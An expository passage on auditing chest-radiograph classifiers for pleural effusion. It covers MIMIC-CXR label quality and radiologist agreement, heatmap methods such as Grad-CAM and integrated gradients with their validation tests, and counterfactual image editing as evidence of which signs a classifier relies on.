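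To check the programs, a radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand. CheXpert and NegBio use the same list of phrases to find mentions of effusion. Of the reports the list picked out, 96.8% did mention effusion, and it found 97.8% of all the reports that did. CheXpert's negative labels were correct 91.9% of the time, but it was much less reliable on hedged wording. The radiologist considered 18 reports uncertain about effusion. CheXpert found 12 of them and wrongly marked another 17 as uncertain. Hedged reports can also be labelled positive, as happened with one that Johnson and colleagues print, which reads "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion".

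This check compares a program with a person reading the same text, so it cannot show whether fluid was visible on the film or whether the patient had any.

### What to do with uncertain and missing labels

Anyone using these labels must decide how to treat the 62% of studies that do not mention effusion. If an auditor discards them, about 66% of the remaining positive and negative studies are positive. Counting them as negative lowers that share to about 24%. AUC does not depend directly on the share of positives, but it does depend on which patients are in the negative group, which differs greatly between the two choices.

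Most of the missing labels probably mean there was no effusion, because radiologists leave many normal findings out of a summary. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists at Cambridge University Hospitals read the Findings and Impression sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately. They found an effusion explicitly ruled out in the Findings of 243 reports, but in the Impression of only 37. The standard labels come from the Impression whenever a report has one, so they miss many negatives stated explicitly in the Findings.

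The few patients whose Impression explicitly rules out an effusion are unlikely to be typical. A radiologist has most reason to write "no effusion" in a summary when another doctor has asked about fluid or an earlier film showed some. Discarding patients with missing labels would therefore leave an unusual comparison group. Counting them as negative would mislabel any patient whose effusion is described in the Findings but left out of the Impression.

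Selecting healthy patients by the "No Finding" label is risky. In the hand-checked reports, the label was correct for only 38% of the studies that had it. Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose reports with a high rate of disease for that check, so the figure is lower than it would be in the full dataset.

Uncertain labels are fewer, but they matter because many of them probably belong to faint or ambiguous effusions. Dropping them from a test set makes the test easier, while counting them all as positive or all as negative mislabels some patients. An auditor can instead keep them as a separate group and examine the classifier's scores for that group. If a finding about the classifier changes with how uncertain labels are handled, it may reflect that choice more than the classifier.

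Published work does not always make these choices clear. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal features of a MIMIC-CXR classifier using labels from the Impression section alone, but does not explain how it treats uncertain or missing labels, so another team could not rebuild the same negative group from its description.

### Do radiologists agree with the labels?

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reports a check of the public labels. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 MIMIC-CXR images, 20 for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. For effusion, one agreed with 11 of the 20 labels and the other with 14. With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 34% to 74% and 48% to 85%. All 20 images were labeled positive for effusion,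 so they provide little evidence of how many effusions the labels miss.

Across all six labels, agreement was 52% for one radiologist and 59% for the other. These totals are a poor guide to effusion because they include "lung cancer", where agreement was only 15% and 30%. MIMIC-CXR has no lung cancer label, so the team used "lung lesion" instead. That label also covers harmless nodules, so the radiologists would have disagreed with some of the "lung cancer" labels even if every original label had been right.

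Rafferty and colleagues then checked the reports for the 71 images where at least one radiologist had disagreed with the label. The reports supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8 and neither in 5. These counts add up to 74, so at least one is wrong, but the majority is too large for that to matter. The team concluded that the labelling programs had caused much of the error. For effusion, the check of 687 reports is evidence against this, since the programs rarely misread a plain statement about fluid. Part of the disagreement must come from the images. The two radiologists disagreed on 24 of the 120 images, and in 19 of these one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease.

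In the 2026 Cambridge study, radiologists read both the reports and the images, so the comparison does not depend on the labelling programs. Two of them labelled the 735 frontal films without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. The combined image label was positive if either radiologist saw an effusion. Fytas and colleagues then tested ten classifiers, all trained on MIMIC-CXR's report labels, against both sets of radiologists' labels.

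| Reference for effusion | AUC of the ten classifiers | Agreement with the image labels (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' labels from the images | 0.92–0.94 | – |
| Findings section, read by hand | 0.82–0.85 | 0.45 |
| Impression section, read by hand | 0.83–0.86 | 0.35 |

The same scores for the same patients thus earn an AUC roughly 0.1 higher when the reference comes from the images. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

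κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version in the table penalises a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" four times as heavily as one between either of them and "uncertain". The two radiologists' agreement with each other on the images was 0.62.

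The Findings and Impression agreed with each other even less, at 0.33, although they come from the same report. Some of this disagreement may be an artefact, because about one in eight MIMIC-CXR reports has Findings but no Impression, so an effusion in those reports can be mentioned only in the Findings. The gap in AUC also varies between hospitals. It was typically only 0.02 to 0.05 on 650 films from Cambridge, where a senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images.

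A short calculation shows how much label error a gap of 0.1 implies. Let A be the AUC against correct labels. Suppose a fraction *f* of the reference's negatives really have an effusion and a fraction *g* of its positives do not. A positive–negative pair is then the right way round with probability (1 − f)(1 − g) and reversed with probability fg. Otherwise, both patients have the same true status, and the classifier's ranking of them is a coin toss. Adding up the cases gives

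measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − f − g)(A − 0.5)

If the image labels were perfect, f + g would have to be about 0.21 to produce a fall from 0.93 to 0.84. This would happen if, for example, 15% of the report's positives and 6% of its negatives were wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the classifier's score, which is unlikely, because people disagree most about faint effusions. The image labels are also imperfect, because the Cambridge radiologists saw only one frontal film. The Boston radiologist often had a lateral view, earlier films and a note on why the patient had come, so a report may correctly record fluid that the frontal film does not show.

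Label errors can raise a classifier's AUC. If radiologists mention leftover fluid more readily when they see a chest drain, even when the fluid is no longer visible, a classifier that relies on drains would do better against the report labels than against the image labels. Auditors can test for this by comparing the two AUCs among patients with the suspected confounder. The image labels are the better reference for questions about visible signs. The report labels are still useful for finding out which features helped a classifier during training, since most classifiers learned from them.

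Small differences between classifiers mean little, whichever reference is used to score them. The ten classifiers' scores are within about 0.03 of each other in each row of the table, and their ranking against the image labels was only weakly related to their ranking against either section of the report.

### Boxes, regions and devices

An audit of known signs requires locations in the image, which the standard labels do not record, but other groups have added some of them. MS-CXR provides boxes that radiologists drew around findings, including effusions, each paired with a phrase describing the finding. Chest ImaGenome provides boxes for 29 anatomical regions, including both costophrenic angles and both sides of the diaphragm. Software placed most of these boxes, so an auditor should inspect a sample before relying on them. An auditor can use boxes to measure how much of a heatmap falls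 on the costophrenic angle, or to restrict an edit to it, but a box cannot separate fluid from a breast shadow that covers the same area.

MIMIC-CXR's "Support Devices" label, which is positive for 28.8% of studies, doesn't separate chest drains from pacemakers, feeding tubes and venous lines. Of these devices, only drains treat effusion, so only they are a useful sign that the patient has or recently had one. An auditor who needs to identify drains can search the reports for terms such as "chest tube" and "pleural catheter", or use Chest ImaGenome, which distinguishes several kinds of device.

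Radiologists can disagree even about whether a film shows a device. Of the two Cambridge radiologists who labelled the 735 films, one recorded devices in 176 and the other in 361. They probably defined "device" differently, so an audit that compares patients with and without devices should define the term first.

### What one hospital can show

Rafferty and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which of four public datasets a PA film came from, using the image alone. The datasets were MIMIC-CXR and one each from Stanford, the NIH and a hospital in Spain. For MIMIC-CXR films, the network's sensitivity and specificity both rounded to 1.000, whereas guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The network may have used lettering, scanner differences or the way each group prepared its files, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

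One reason to audit within MIMIC-CXR is that all its images come from one hospital, so recognising the hospital cannot help a classifier. In the pneumonia study from Mount Sinai and the NIH, recognising the hospital helped a great deal. If an auditor adds effusion cases from another dataset, recognising the source can help again unless effusion is equally common in both. Even within MIMIC-CXR, a classifier can identify some of the hospital's wards and scanners from the lettering on the films.

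If an auditor demonstrates a shortcut in a classifier using Boston images, the classifier really does have that shortcut. Its harm elsewhere depends on whether the confounder is equally common there and is still associated with effusion. Failing to find a shortcut in Boston images is weaker evidence that the classifier has none, because a cue that hardly varies at one hospital may vary a lot at another. Patients from one emergency department also do not represent those of a screening clinic.

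The evidence on how well classifiers transfer between hospitals is mixed. In Rafferty and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUC across six labels of 0.893 on its own hospital's images, 0.725 on the Spanish images and 0.510 on Stanford's, which is close to guessing. The Cambridge results for effusion are hard to reconcile with so large a drop, because classifiers trained only on Stanford, NIH or Spanish data reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR films when scored against the image labels. The two studies tested transfer in opposite directions and covered different diseases, but a mismatch in how the images were prepared could also push a sound classifier's performance towards chance. An auditor who sees such a drop should compare the brightness and format of the two sets of images before concluding that the classifier learned a shortcut.

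## Can heatmaps show which signs a classifier used?

A heatmap can show roughly where in a radiograph a classifier found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. Heatmaps are still the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review by Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026). They cite a survey of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, but only one formally measured how good the explanations were.

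### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the most common methods in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the last layer in which the network still keeps track of position. There, each internal feature has a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the feature responds in each part of the image. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the response of feature *k* in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells and *z* the logit. Grad-CAM gives feature *k* the weight

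αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

This is the average effect on the logit of a small increase in one cell. The heatmap is then

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose an effusion classifier has two features, each with a map of four cells. Like DenseNet-121, it averages each feature map, giving h₁ and h₂, and its logit is z = 4h₁ − h₂. With the responses in the table, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2, so the logit is 2. Raising one of the four cells by 1 raises the average by 0.25, so α₁ is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and α₂ is −1 × 0.25 = −0.25.

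| Part of the image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The weighted sums add up to the logit, but the heatmap keeps only the positive ones, so it leaves out the upper half's evidence against an effusion. The lower-left cell is also blank, because its evidence for and against an effusion cancels out. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to map the evidence against a finding.

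This calculation does not depend on what feature 1 responds to, so the heatmap would be identical whether that is the curved edge of a meniscus, a chest drain or the lower border of a breast.

Real heatmaps are also coarse. The networks in the original paper had grids of 14 × 14 cells, and DenseNet-121 has a 7 × 7 grid when its input is 224 pixels wide. If the radiograph covers 35 cm of the body, each cell in the 7 × 7 grid is 5 cm wide, which is enough to hold a costophrenic angle, part of a drain and the edge of a breast. Software then stretches and smooths the grid to fit the radiograph, so the heatmap looks more precise than it is.

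Most chest radiograph classifiers predict a dozen or more findings from the same internal features. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that sharing features can make Grad-CAM ambiguous, because the gradients for different findings overlap. The heatmap for effusion may therefore resemble the one for atelectasis, which often occurs in the same place.

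### How integrated gradients scores each pixel

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a finer-grained method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the image *x* with a baseline *x′*, often a completely black image. The software fades from the baseline to the image in 20 to 300 steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output F is to each pixel. The score of pixel *i* is

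IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

The fading matters because a network's output can level off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a quantity *x* rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For an image in which *x* is 2, the gradient is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give *x* a score of zero. As *x* goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in *x* gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

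When two features work together, the credit each gets depends partly on the method. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is zero for both, and the image has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A method that averages over both orders of adding the features gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

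The choice of baseline also matters for radiographs, because a black baseline makes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) zero for every black pixel. Clear lung is nearly black, so it gets almost no score, even if the classifier relies on its darkness to rule out fluid.

### The deletion test

One way to check a heatmap is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier's output falls. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) scored heatmaps this way. They removed pixels in order of importance, plotted the predicted probability against the fraction removed, and calculated the area under the curve. A small area means the probability fell quickly, so the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the output. An insertion test instead adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, and a quick rise in probability means they mattered.

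For example, suppose a classifier gives an image divided into four regions an effusion probability of 0.90. Removing the regions in one heatmap's order lowers the probability to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the area under the curve is about 0.28. Another heatmap's order gives 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, so the area is about 0.71. The first heatmap is the better guide to this classifier because its area is smaller.

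Petsiuk and colleagues preferred this test to comparing heatmaps with outlines drawn by people. If a classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, a heatmap that correctly marked the grass would score badly against an outline of the cow. A heatmap that exposes such a shortcut should score well on the deletion test, so a good score does not mean that the classifier is sound.

The test's main weakness is that something has to replace the removed pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. On a chest radiograph, the replacement can also look like a finding. A black patch over a blunted costophrenic angle resembles air and a white one resembles fluid, so the choice of colour alone could change the result. An auditor can try several replacements and remove random patches of the same size,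 as DeGrave and colleagues did when they tested the left–right markers.

If altering the lower chest reduces the output much more than altering the control patches, that is good evidence that the output depends on something in the lower chest. To find out whether this is a meniscus, a drain or breast tissue, the auditor has to vary one while keeping the others fixed. One way is to compare original and edited images, although a map of the differences between them has some of the same limitations as a heatmap.

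A heatmap is more informative when it highlights an area where no known sign could appear. If the output depends on a left–right marker or the lettering in a corner, the classifier is using something other than the signs of effusion. Other confounders, such as view position, sharpness and contrast, affect the whole image, and a classifier that relied on them could still produce a heatmap centred on the lungs.

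### Do heatmaps reflect what the network learned?

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not learn anything useful from, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

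Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers the team randomised. With integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible much longer. The outline probably lasted because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. On a radiograph, the ribs and the border of the heart could show through in the same way, and a viewer might mistake them for evidence of what the classifier used.

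*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the task. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Passing is weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate, since the heatmap can depend on the model's weights and still mark the wrong places.

To check whether heatmaps marked the image regions a network used, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how the network's output changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap scores was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Even Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with this direct test of the network.

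Heatmaps have also often matched experts' outlines poorly. Later researchers cite a 2022 chest radiograph benchmark by Saporta and colleagues as evidence that Grad-CAM and similar methods often locate disease poorly even when the heatmaps look plausible. Durak and colleagues describe a mammography study in which the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the lesion an expert had marked 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time for two variants. As with any positive control, a miss could mean that the heatmap was wrong or that the network was relying on something else.

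### Can heatmaps reveal a planted shortcut?

Planting a shortcut in the training data removes this ambiguity. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used hand radiographs labelled by bone age, knee radiographs labelled for arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, the target class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same feature to new images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the target class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

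The team then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity for networks that used the tag and for normal networks that ignored it. On this scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hand: used | Hand: ignored | Knee: used | Knee: ignored | Dogs: used | Dogs: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
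| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.)

The "ignored" columns show that heatmaps marked the tag nearly as strongly when the network did not use it as when it did, and for dogs the plain gradient marked the unused tag more strongly. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the auditor knows what a normal network's heatmap would look like. The methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the shortcut.

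Detecting an unknown shortcut is harder still, because the auditor may not think to look at images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of untagged images were not useful for detecting one. They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. Among those who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The SmoothGrad median was also 3 among people who had been told about possible shortcuts.

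The study did not test Grad-CAM, so its figures do not apply directly to the method that most chest radiograph studies use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the study's general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do so.

### A 2026 audit of pneumonia classifiers by sex

Heatmaps are more useful when researchers measure them across many patients. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a pneumonia classifier five times on a public dataset and averaged the results. They tested it on 1,000 radiographs, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The AUC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, with 55 false alarms among the men and 73 among the women.

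The team then calculated how much of each Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the lung outline. The average was 64.7% for men and 60.8% for women, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4). The share was lowest for false alarms, at 48.9% for men and 42.0% for women, but the difference between the sexes in that group could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the classifier responded to breast tissue or other features outside the lungs. Another is that the lungs fill less of the image in women. If they filled 35% of a man's radiograph and 31% of a woman's, the share of an evenly spread heatmap inside the lungs would differ by four percentage points, whatever features the classifier used. The audit's measure does not correct for this. It also counts any breast shadow that overlaps the lungs as inside them, so it could miss much of the effect it is meant to detect.

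Haupt and colleagues say the difference can suggest hypotheses but is not causal evidence, and that testing it would require masking regions or evening out their brightness. They also trained a version with balanced batches and a penalty for encoding sex. False alarms became more even, at 69 for women and 63 for men, but the gap in sensitivity grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points in men's favour. The intervals for both sensitivity gaps include zero.

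The lung outline would be a poor choice for auditing an effusion classifier. Software that traces the lungs may leave out the part the fluid has whitened, so a sound classifier could score low. The Chest ImaGenome boxes would suit effusion better if the auditor divides each box's share of the heatmap by its share of the image.

### Do heatmaps show that a classifier avoids confounders?

*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from heatmaps, that its system's predictions rely on "anatomically relevant areas instead of dataset-specific confounders". The developers based this on seven heatmap methods, which they applied to images with confirmed findings. The system covers 14 findings and was developed on 108,494 radiographs from an online competition. Five networks process frontal images, another five process lateral ones, and further models combine their outputs. For effusion,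 the AUC was 0.924 on frontal images and 0.951 on lateral ones.

The heatmaps do not show that the classifier used the known signs of effusion. On lateral images, the effusion heatmaps centred on the costophrenic angle, where a sound classifier should find fluid, but a drain can lie there too. Looking only at positive cases makes a shortcut harder to detect, because it is easiest to see when it causes a mistake, such as a high effusion score for a patient whose drain remains after the fluid has gone.

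The published heatmaps also come from individual networks, not from the complete system. The models that combine the networks use inputs such as the ranking of the 14 findings by probability for each image. These findings include "Support Devices", which the system detects with an AUC of 0.977 on frontal images. The final effusion score could therefore rise because a device is present, and no single network's heatmap would show this. The developers judged the heatmaps by eye and acknowledge that they did not measure how well the heatmaps located disease. The system may well avoid confounders, but testing this would require comparing its scores for patients with and without each one.

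### Heatmaps as a first check

The best argument for heatmaps is that they take little computation and sometimes point to a problem nobody had thought of. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so an auditor can run it on an entire test set. Durak and colleagues still recommend it as the first choice for finding where a classifier's evidence lies.

Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on similar images but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps centred on faces and hair, which led the team to check the training data. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.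 Most of the evidence that the network had relied on gender came from the count and the retraining rather than the heatmaps.

An auditor of an effusion classifier could work in a similar way, starting with false alarms and images whose heatmaps fall mostly on lettering, markers or the area outside the body. The auditor should then test any suspicious feature by changing the feature itself. Training one copy of the classifier with a planted tag and another without one would also help check the heatmap method. If the heatmaps of tagged images look the same for both copies, the method is unlikely to expose a real shortcut of that kind in the original classifier.

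## Do edited images show that a classifier relies on the known signs?

Edited images can show what has to change in a radiograph for the classifier's output to change, which a heatmap cannot. An auditor takes a film that the classifier scores as an effusion, has a program alter it until the score falls, and compares the original with the altered version, called a counterfactual image. The classifier may well be using the fluid if the meniscus has gone and the costophrenic angle is sharp again, or it may be using a chest drain if only the drain has vanished. In practice, edits that flip an effusion classifier's output tend to change the known signs, but they often change other things too, and then the auditor cannot tell from the edited image which change mattered.

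### How the MIMIC-CXR audit edited its images

In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (2022), Singla, Eslami and colleagues were among the first to measure such edits against a clinical definition of effusion. They audited a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to recognise 14 findings on about 198,000 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. They counted uncertain mentions of a finding in the reports as positive. The classifier's AUC for effusion was 0.95 on patients outside the training set.

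Their editing program has two parts. An encoder E condenses a radiograph *x* into a list of numbers, and a generator G draws a new radiograph from that list. The generator also receives a target *c*, the probability of effusion that the classifier should return for the new image:

x_c = G(E(x), c)

Raising *c* from 0 to 1 in ten steps gives a series of images that runs from no effusion to an obvious one. The classifier stays frozen while the encoder and generator train on a weighted sum of three losses:

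L = λ₁L_realism + λ₂L_classifier + λ₃L_reconstruction

The realism loss comes from a discriminator, another network trained to distinguish real radiographs from generated ones. The loss is high when the discriminator can easily identify the generator's images. Without a constraint like this, a program can flip a classifier's prediction with changes too faint to see.

The classifier loss grows as the classifier's probability *p* for the edited image moves away from the target. Its main part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single finding is

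D = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 0 if the classifier returns 0.9, about 0.51 if it returns 0.5, and about 1.76 if it returns 0.1.

The reconstruction loss is meant to keep the image recognisable as the same patient. The generator must return the original image when the target equals the original output, and must be able to undo any edit it makes. The loss averages errors separately within the lungs, the heart and the background, so that mistakes in a small region still count. An object detector adds a penalty when a device such as a pacemaker is missing from the reconstruction. But the loss never compares the edited image directly with the original, so a device can fade from the edited image if enough trace remains for the generator to restore it.

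Of the edits aimed at effusion, 97% flipped the classifier's decision, which the team defined as moving the probability by more than 0.8. When the team trained the generator without the classifier loss, the share fell to 43%. CycleGAN, an established method that translates between two sets of images without using the classifier during training, flipped 49%, although its images looked more realistic. The 97% figure shows that the generator learned the task it was trained for, but it doesn't measure whether the edits make clinical sense.

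### The score for a healthy costophrenic recess

To measure the edits, the team trained object detectors to score how healthy the costophrenic recess looks. Measuring the angle itself would have required an expert to mark three points on every film. The training films had either "blunting of the costophrenic angle" or "lungs are clear" in their reports, and the team drew boxes around the recess by hand in 300 films of each kind. The recess score is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the recess is healthy. The team used this detector only for evaluation, so training could not tune the edits to raise or lower the score.

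Suppose a film has a recess score of 0.35 and the classifier gives it an effusion probability of 0.92. With the target set to 0, the generator returns an edited copy with a probability of 0.04 and a recess score of 0.70. The difference in recess score, original minus edited, is 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. A negative difference means the recess looks healthier after the edit, as expected if the classifier relies on fluid there.

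Singla and colleagues calculated this difference for two groups of real films, one with probabilities below 0.2, which they edited towards effusion, and one with probabilities above 0.8, which they edited away from it. A paired t-test then compares the mean difference *d* with its standard error:

t = d / (s/√n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of films. Comparing each film with its own edited copy largely cancels out stable differences between patients, such as build.

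| Direction of edit | Films | Mean score before | Mean score after | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards effusion | 218 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Away from effusion | 217 | 0.42 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.27 |

Both changes go in the expected direction, and neither is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Their exact size is less certain because the published 95% confidence intervals (0.06 to 0.13 and −0.18 to −0.09) are centred on smaller differences than those in the table, so there is an error somewhere.

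The recess also changed less than the output did. The two groups of real films differ by 0.27 in mean recess score. Edits towards effusion covered about half of that gap and edits away from it about 70%, even though nearly all of them moved the classifier's output from one end of its range to the other. The changes in recess score also varied widely. If they are roughly normally distributed, between a quarter and a third of the edits left the score unchanged or moved it the wrong way. In those films, either the detector misjudged the recess or something else moved the output, possibly another known sign, such as the veil of fluid on a bedside film, or a confounder.

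The score may also reflect things other than the angle. Patients whose reports describe clear lungs are generally healthier, and presumably more of them can stand for a PA film. A detector trained on those films could respond partly to how dark the lower lung is, or to the view position.

The same audit measured heart enlargement (cardiomegaly) by dividing the heart's width by the chest's. Edits towards cardiomegaly raised this ratio by only 0.03 on average, whereas the real groups differed by 0.10, so a small change in the measured sign can accompany a complete change in the classifier's output. Edits away from cardiomegaly lowered the ratio by 0.14, more than the real difference.

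### Vanishing pacemakers

After editing, a detector still found only 52% of the pacemakers it had found in the original images, and 63% of the other hardware. The supplement appears to list the pacemaker result under the cardiomegaly edits, so the rate for effusion edits could differ. The detector was only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some devices that were still there.

Some pacemakers disappear from the edited images as the classifier's output falls, apparently because the generator draws small objects badly. The supplement contains good evidence for this explanation. When Singla and colleagues trained a generator without the classifier loss, 55% of pacemakers remained in the edited images, almost the same share as with the loss. The disappearance of a pacemaker therefore doesn't show that the classifier was using it.

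The team also tested the pacemaker directly by erasing it from 300 images that the classifier had labeled positive for cardiomegaly and filling the gap to match its surroundings. The probability changed by 0.03 on average, which they considered negligible, although a fall from 0.99 to 0.96 would cut the odds by about three quarters. Even so, this small experiment addresses the audit's question more directly than the recess test does, because it measures how the output changes when one thing in the image is changed.

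### Did the recess cause the change in output?

Singla and colleagues call the mean difference in the recess score an average causal effect. In one sense it is, since setting the target to 0 causes the generator to produce a healthier-looking recess. But an auditor wants to know whether a healthier recess causes the classifier's output to fall. The test can't establish this, because the generator changes many things at once and the test shows only that the recess and the output changed together.

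Suppose that in the invented image the generator repaired the recess and also removed a chest drain. The table gives the logits for four versions of the film from two imaginary classifiers, one that depends mostly on the recess and one that depends mostly on the drain.

| Version of the film | Recess score | Logit, recess classifier | Logit, drain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
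| Recess repaired and drain removed | 0.70 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Recess repaired, drain kept | 0.70 | −2.2 | 1.9 |
| Drain removed, recess kept | 0.35 | 1.4 | −2.7 |

The recess test uses only the top two rows, where the two classifiers give identical results. Both would therefore pass, even though the drain classifier relies little on the recess. The classifiers differ in the bottom two rows. Repairing the recess alone lowers the drain classifier's logit by only 0.5, compared with 4.6 for the other classifier.

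The audit therefore also needs an edit confined to the recess. An auditor could alter only the pixels inside the recess box, confirm that the recess score has risen, and measure the change in the logit. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the lung would serve as a control. Reversing the test would also help, either by blunting the recess in a healthy film or by pasting the original recess into the fully edited copy. If the output changes with the recess each time, the classifier uses something in the recess. The auditor should run this test on upright films, since a sound classifier might barely respond to the recess when the patient is lying flat.

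Singla and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the classifier "relied on clinically relevant radiographic features". That may be true, but the paired test does not establish it. They come close to saying so in their discussion, where they call counterfactual reasoning incomplete without a causal structure and explicit interventions.

### StylEx: one attribute at a time

Google's StylEx avoids part of this problem by splitting the change into separate attributes. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers, many of which each affect a single visible property, such as the size of the heart. Lang, Cole-Lewis and their team trained the generator to reproduce each image along with the classifier's output for it. They then raised and lowered one number at a time by four standard deviations in 1,000 images.

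For each of the 5,952 numbers, they recorded how often changing it moved the classifier's probability by more than 0.15. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and any others that did not move the output in a consistent direction. This usually left fewer than ten per classifier.

One of the classifiers sorted chest radiographs from India and the NIH into normal and abnormal, with an AUC of 0.969. StylEx edits showed that, besides the enlarged left ventricle, a wider mediastinum or a more prominent aorta raised the predicted probability of abnormality. Radiologists know both signs, so the method passed its positive control. Google's team did not test effusion separately, so there is no comparable control for it.

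Exposure also affected the abnormality classifier, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Underexposed images have the higher probability of abnormality in the abstract and discussion, while overexposed, darker images have it in the results and supplement. The second account is probably right, because the supplement describes the edited images in most detail. Exposure is not a sign of disease in either case, and the expert panel suspected that the classifier had picked up a difference between bedside and standard films, since bedside films vary more in exposure and come from sicker patients. An effusion classifier could have the same weakness, which would be harder to spot because fluid also changes how bright the lung looks.

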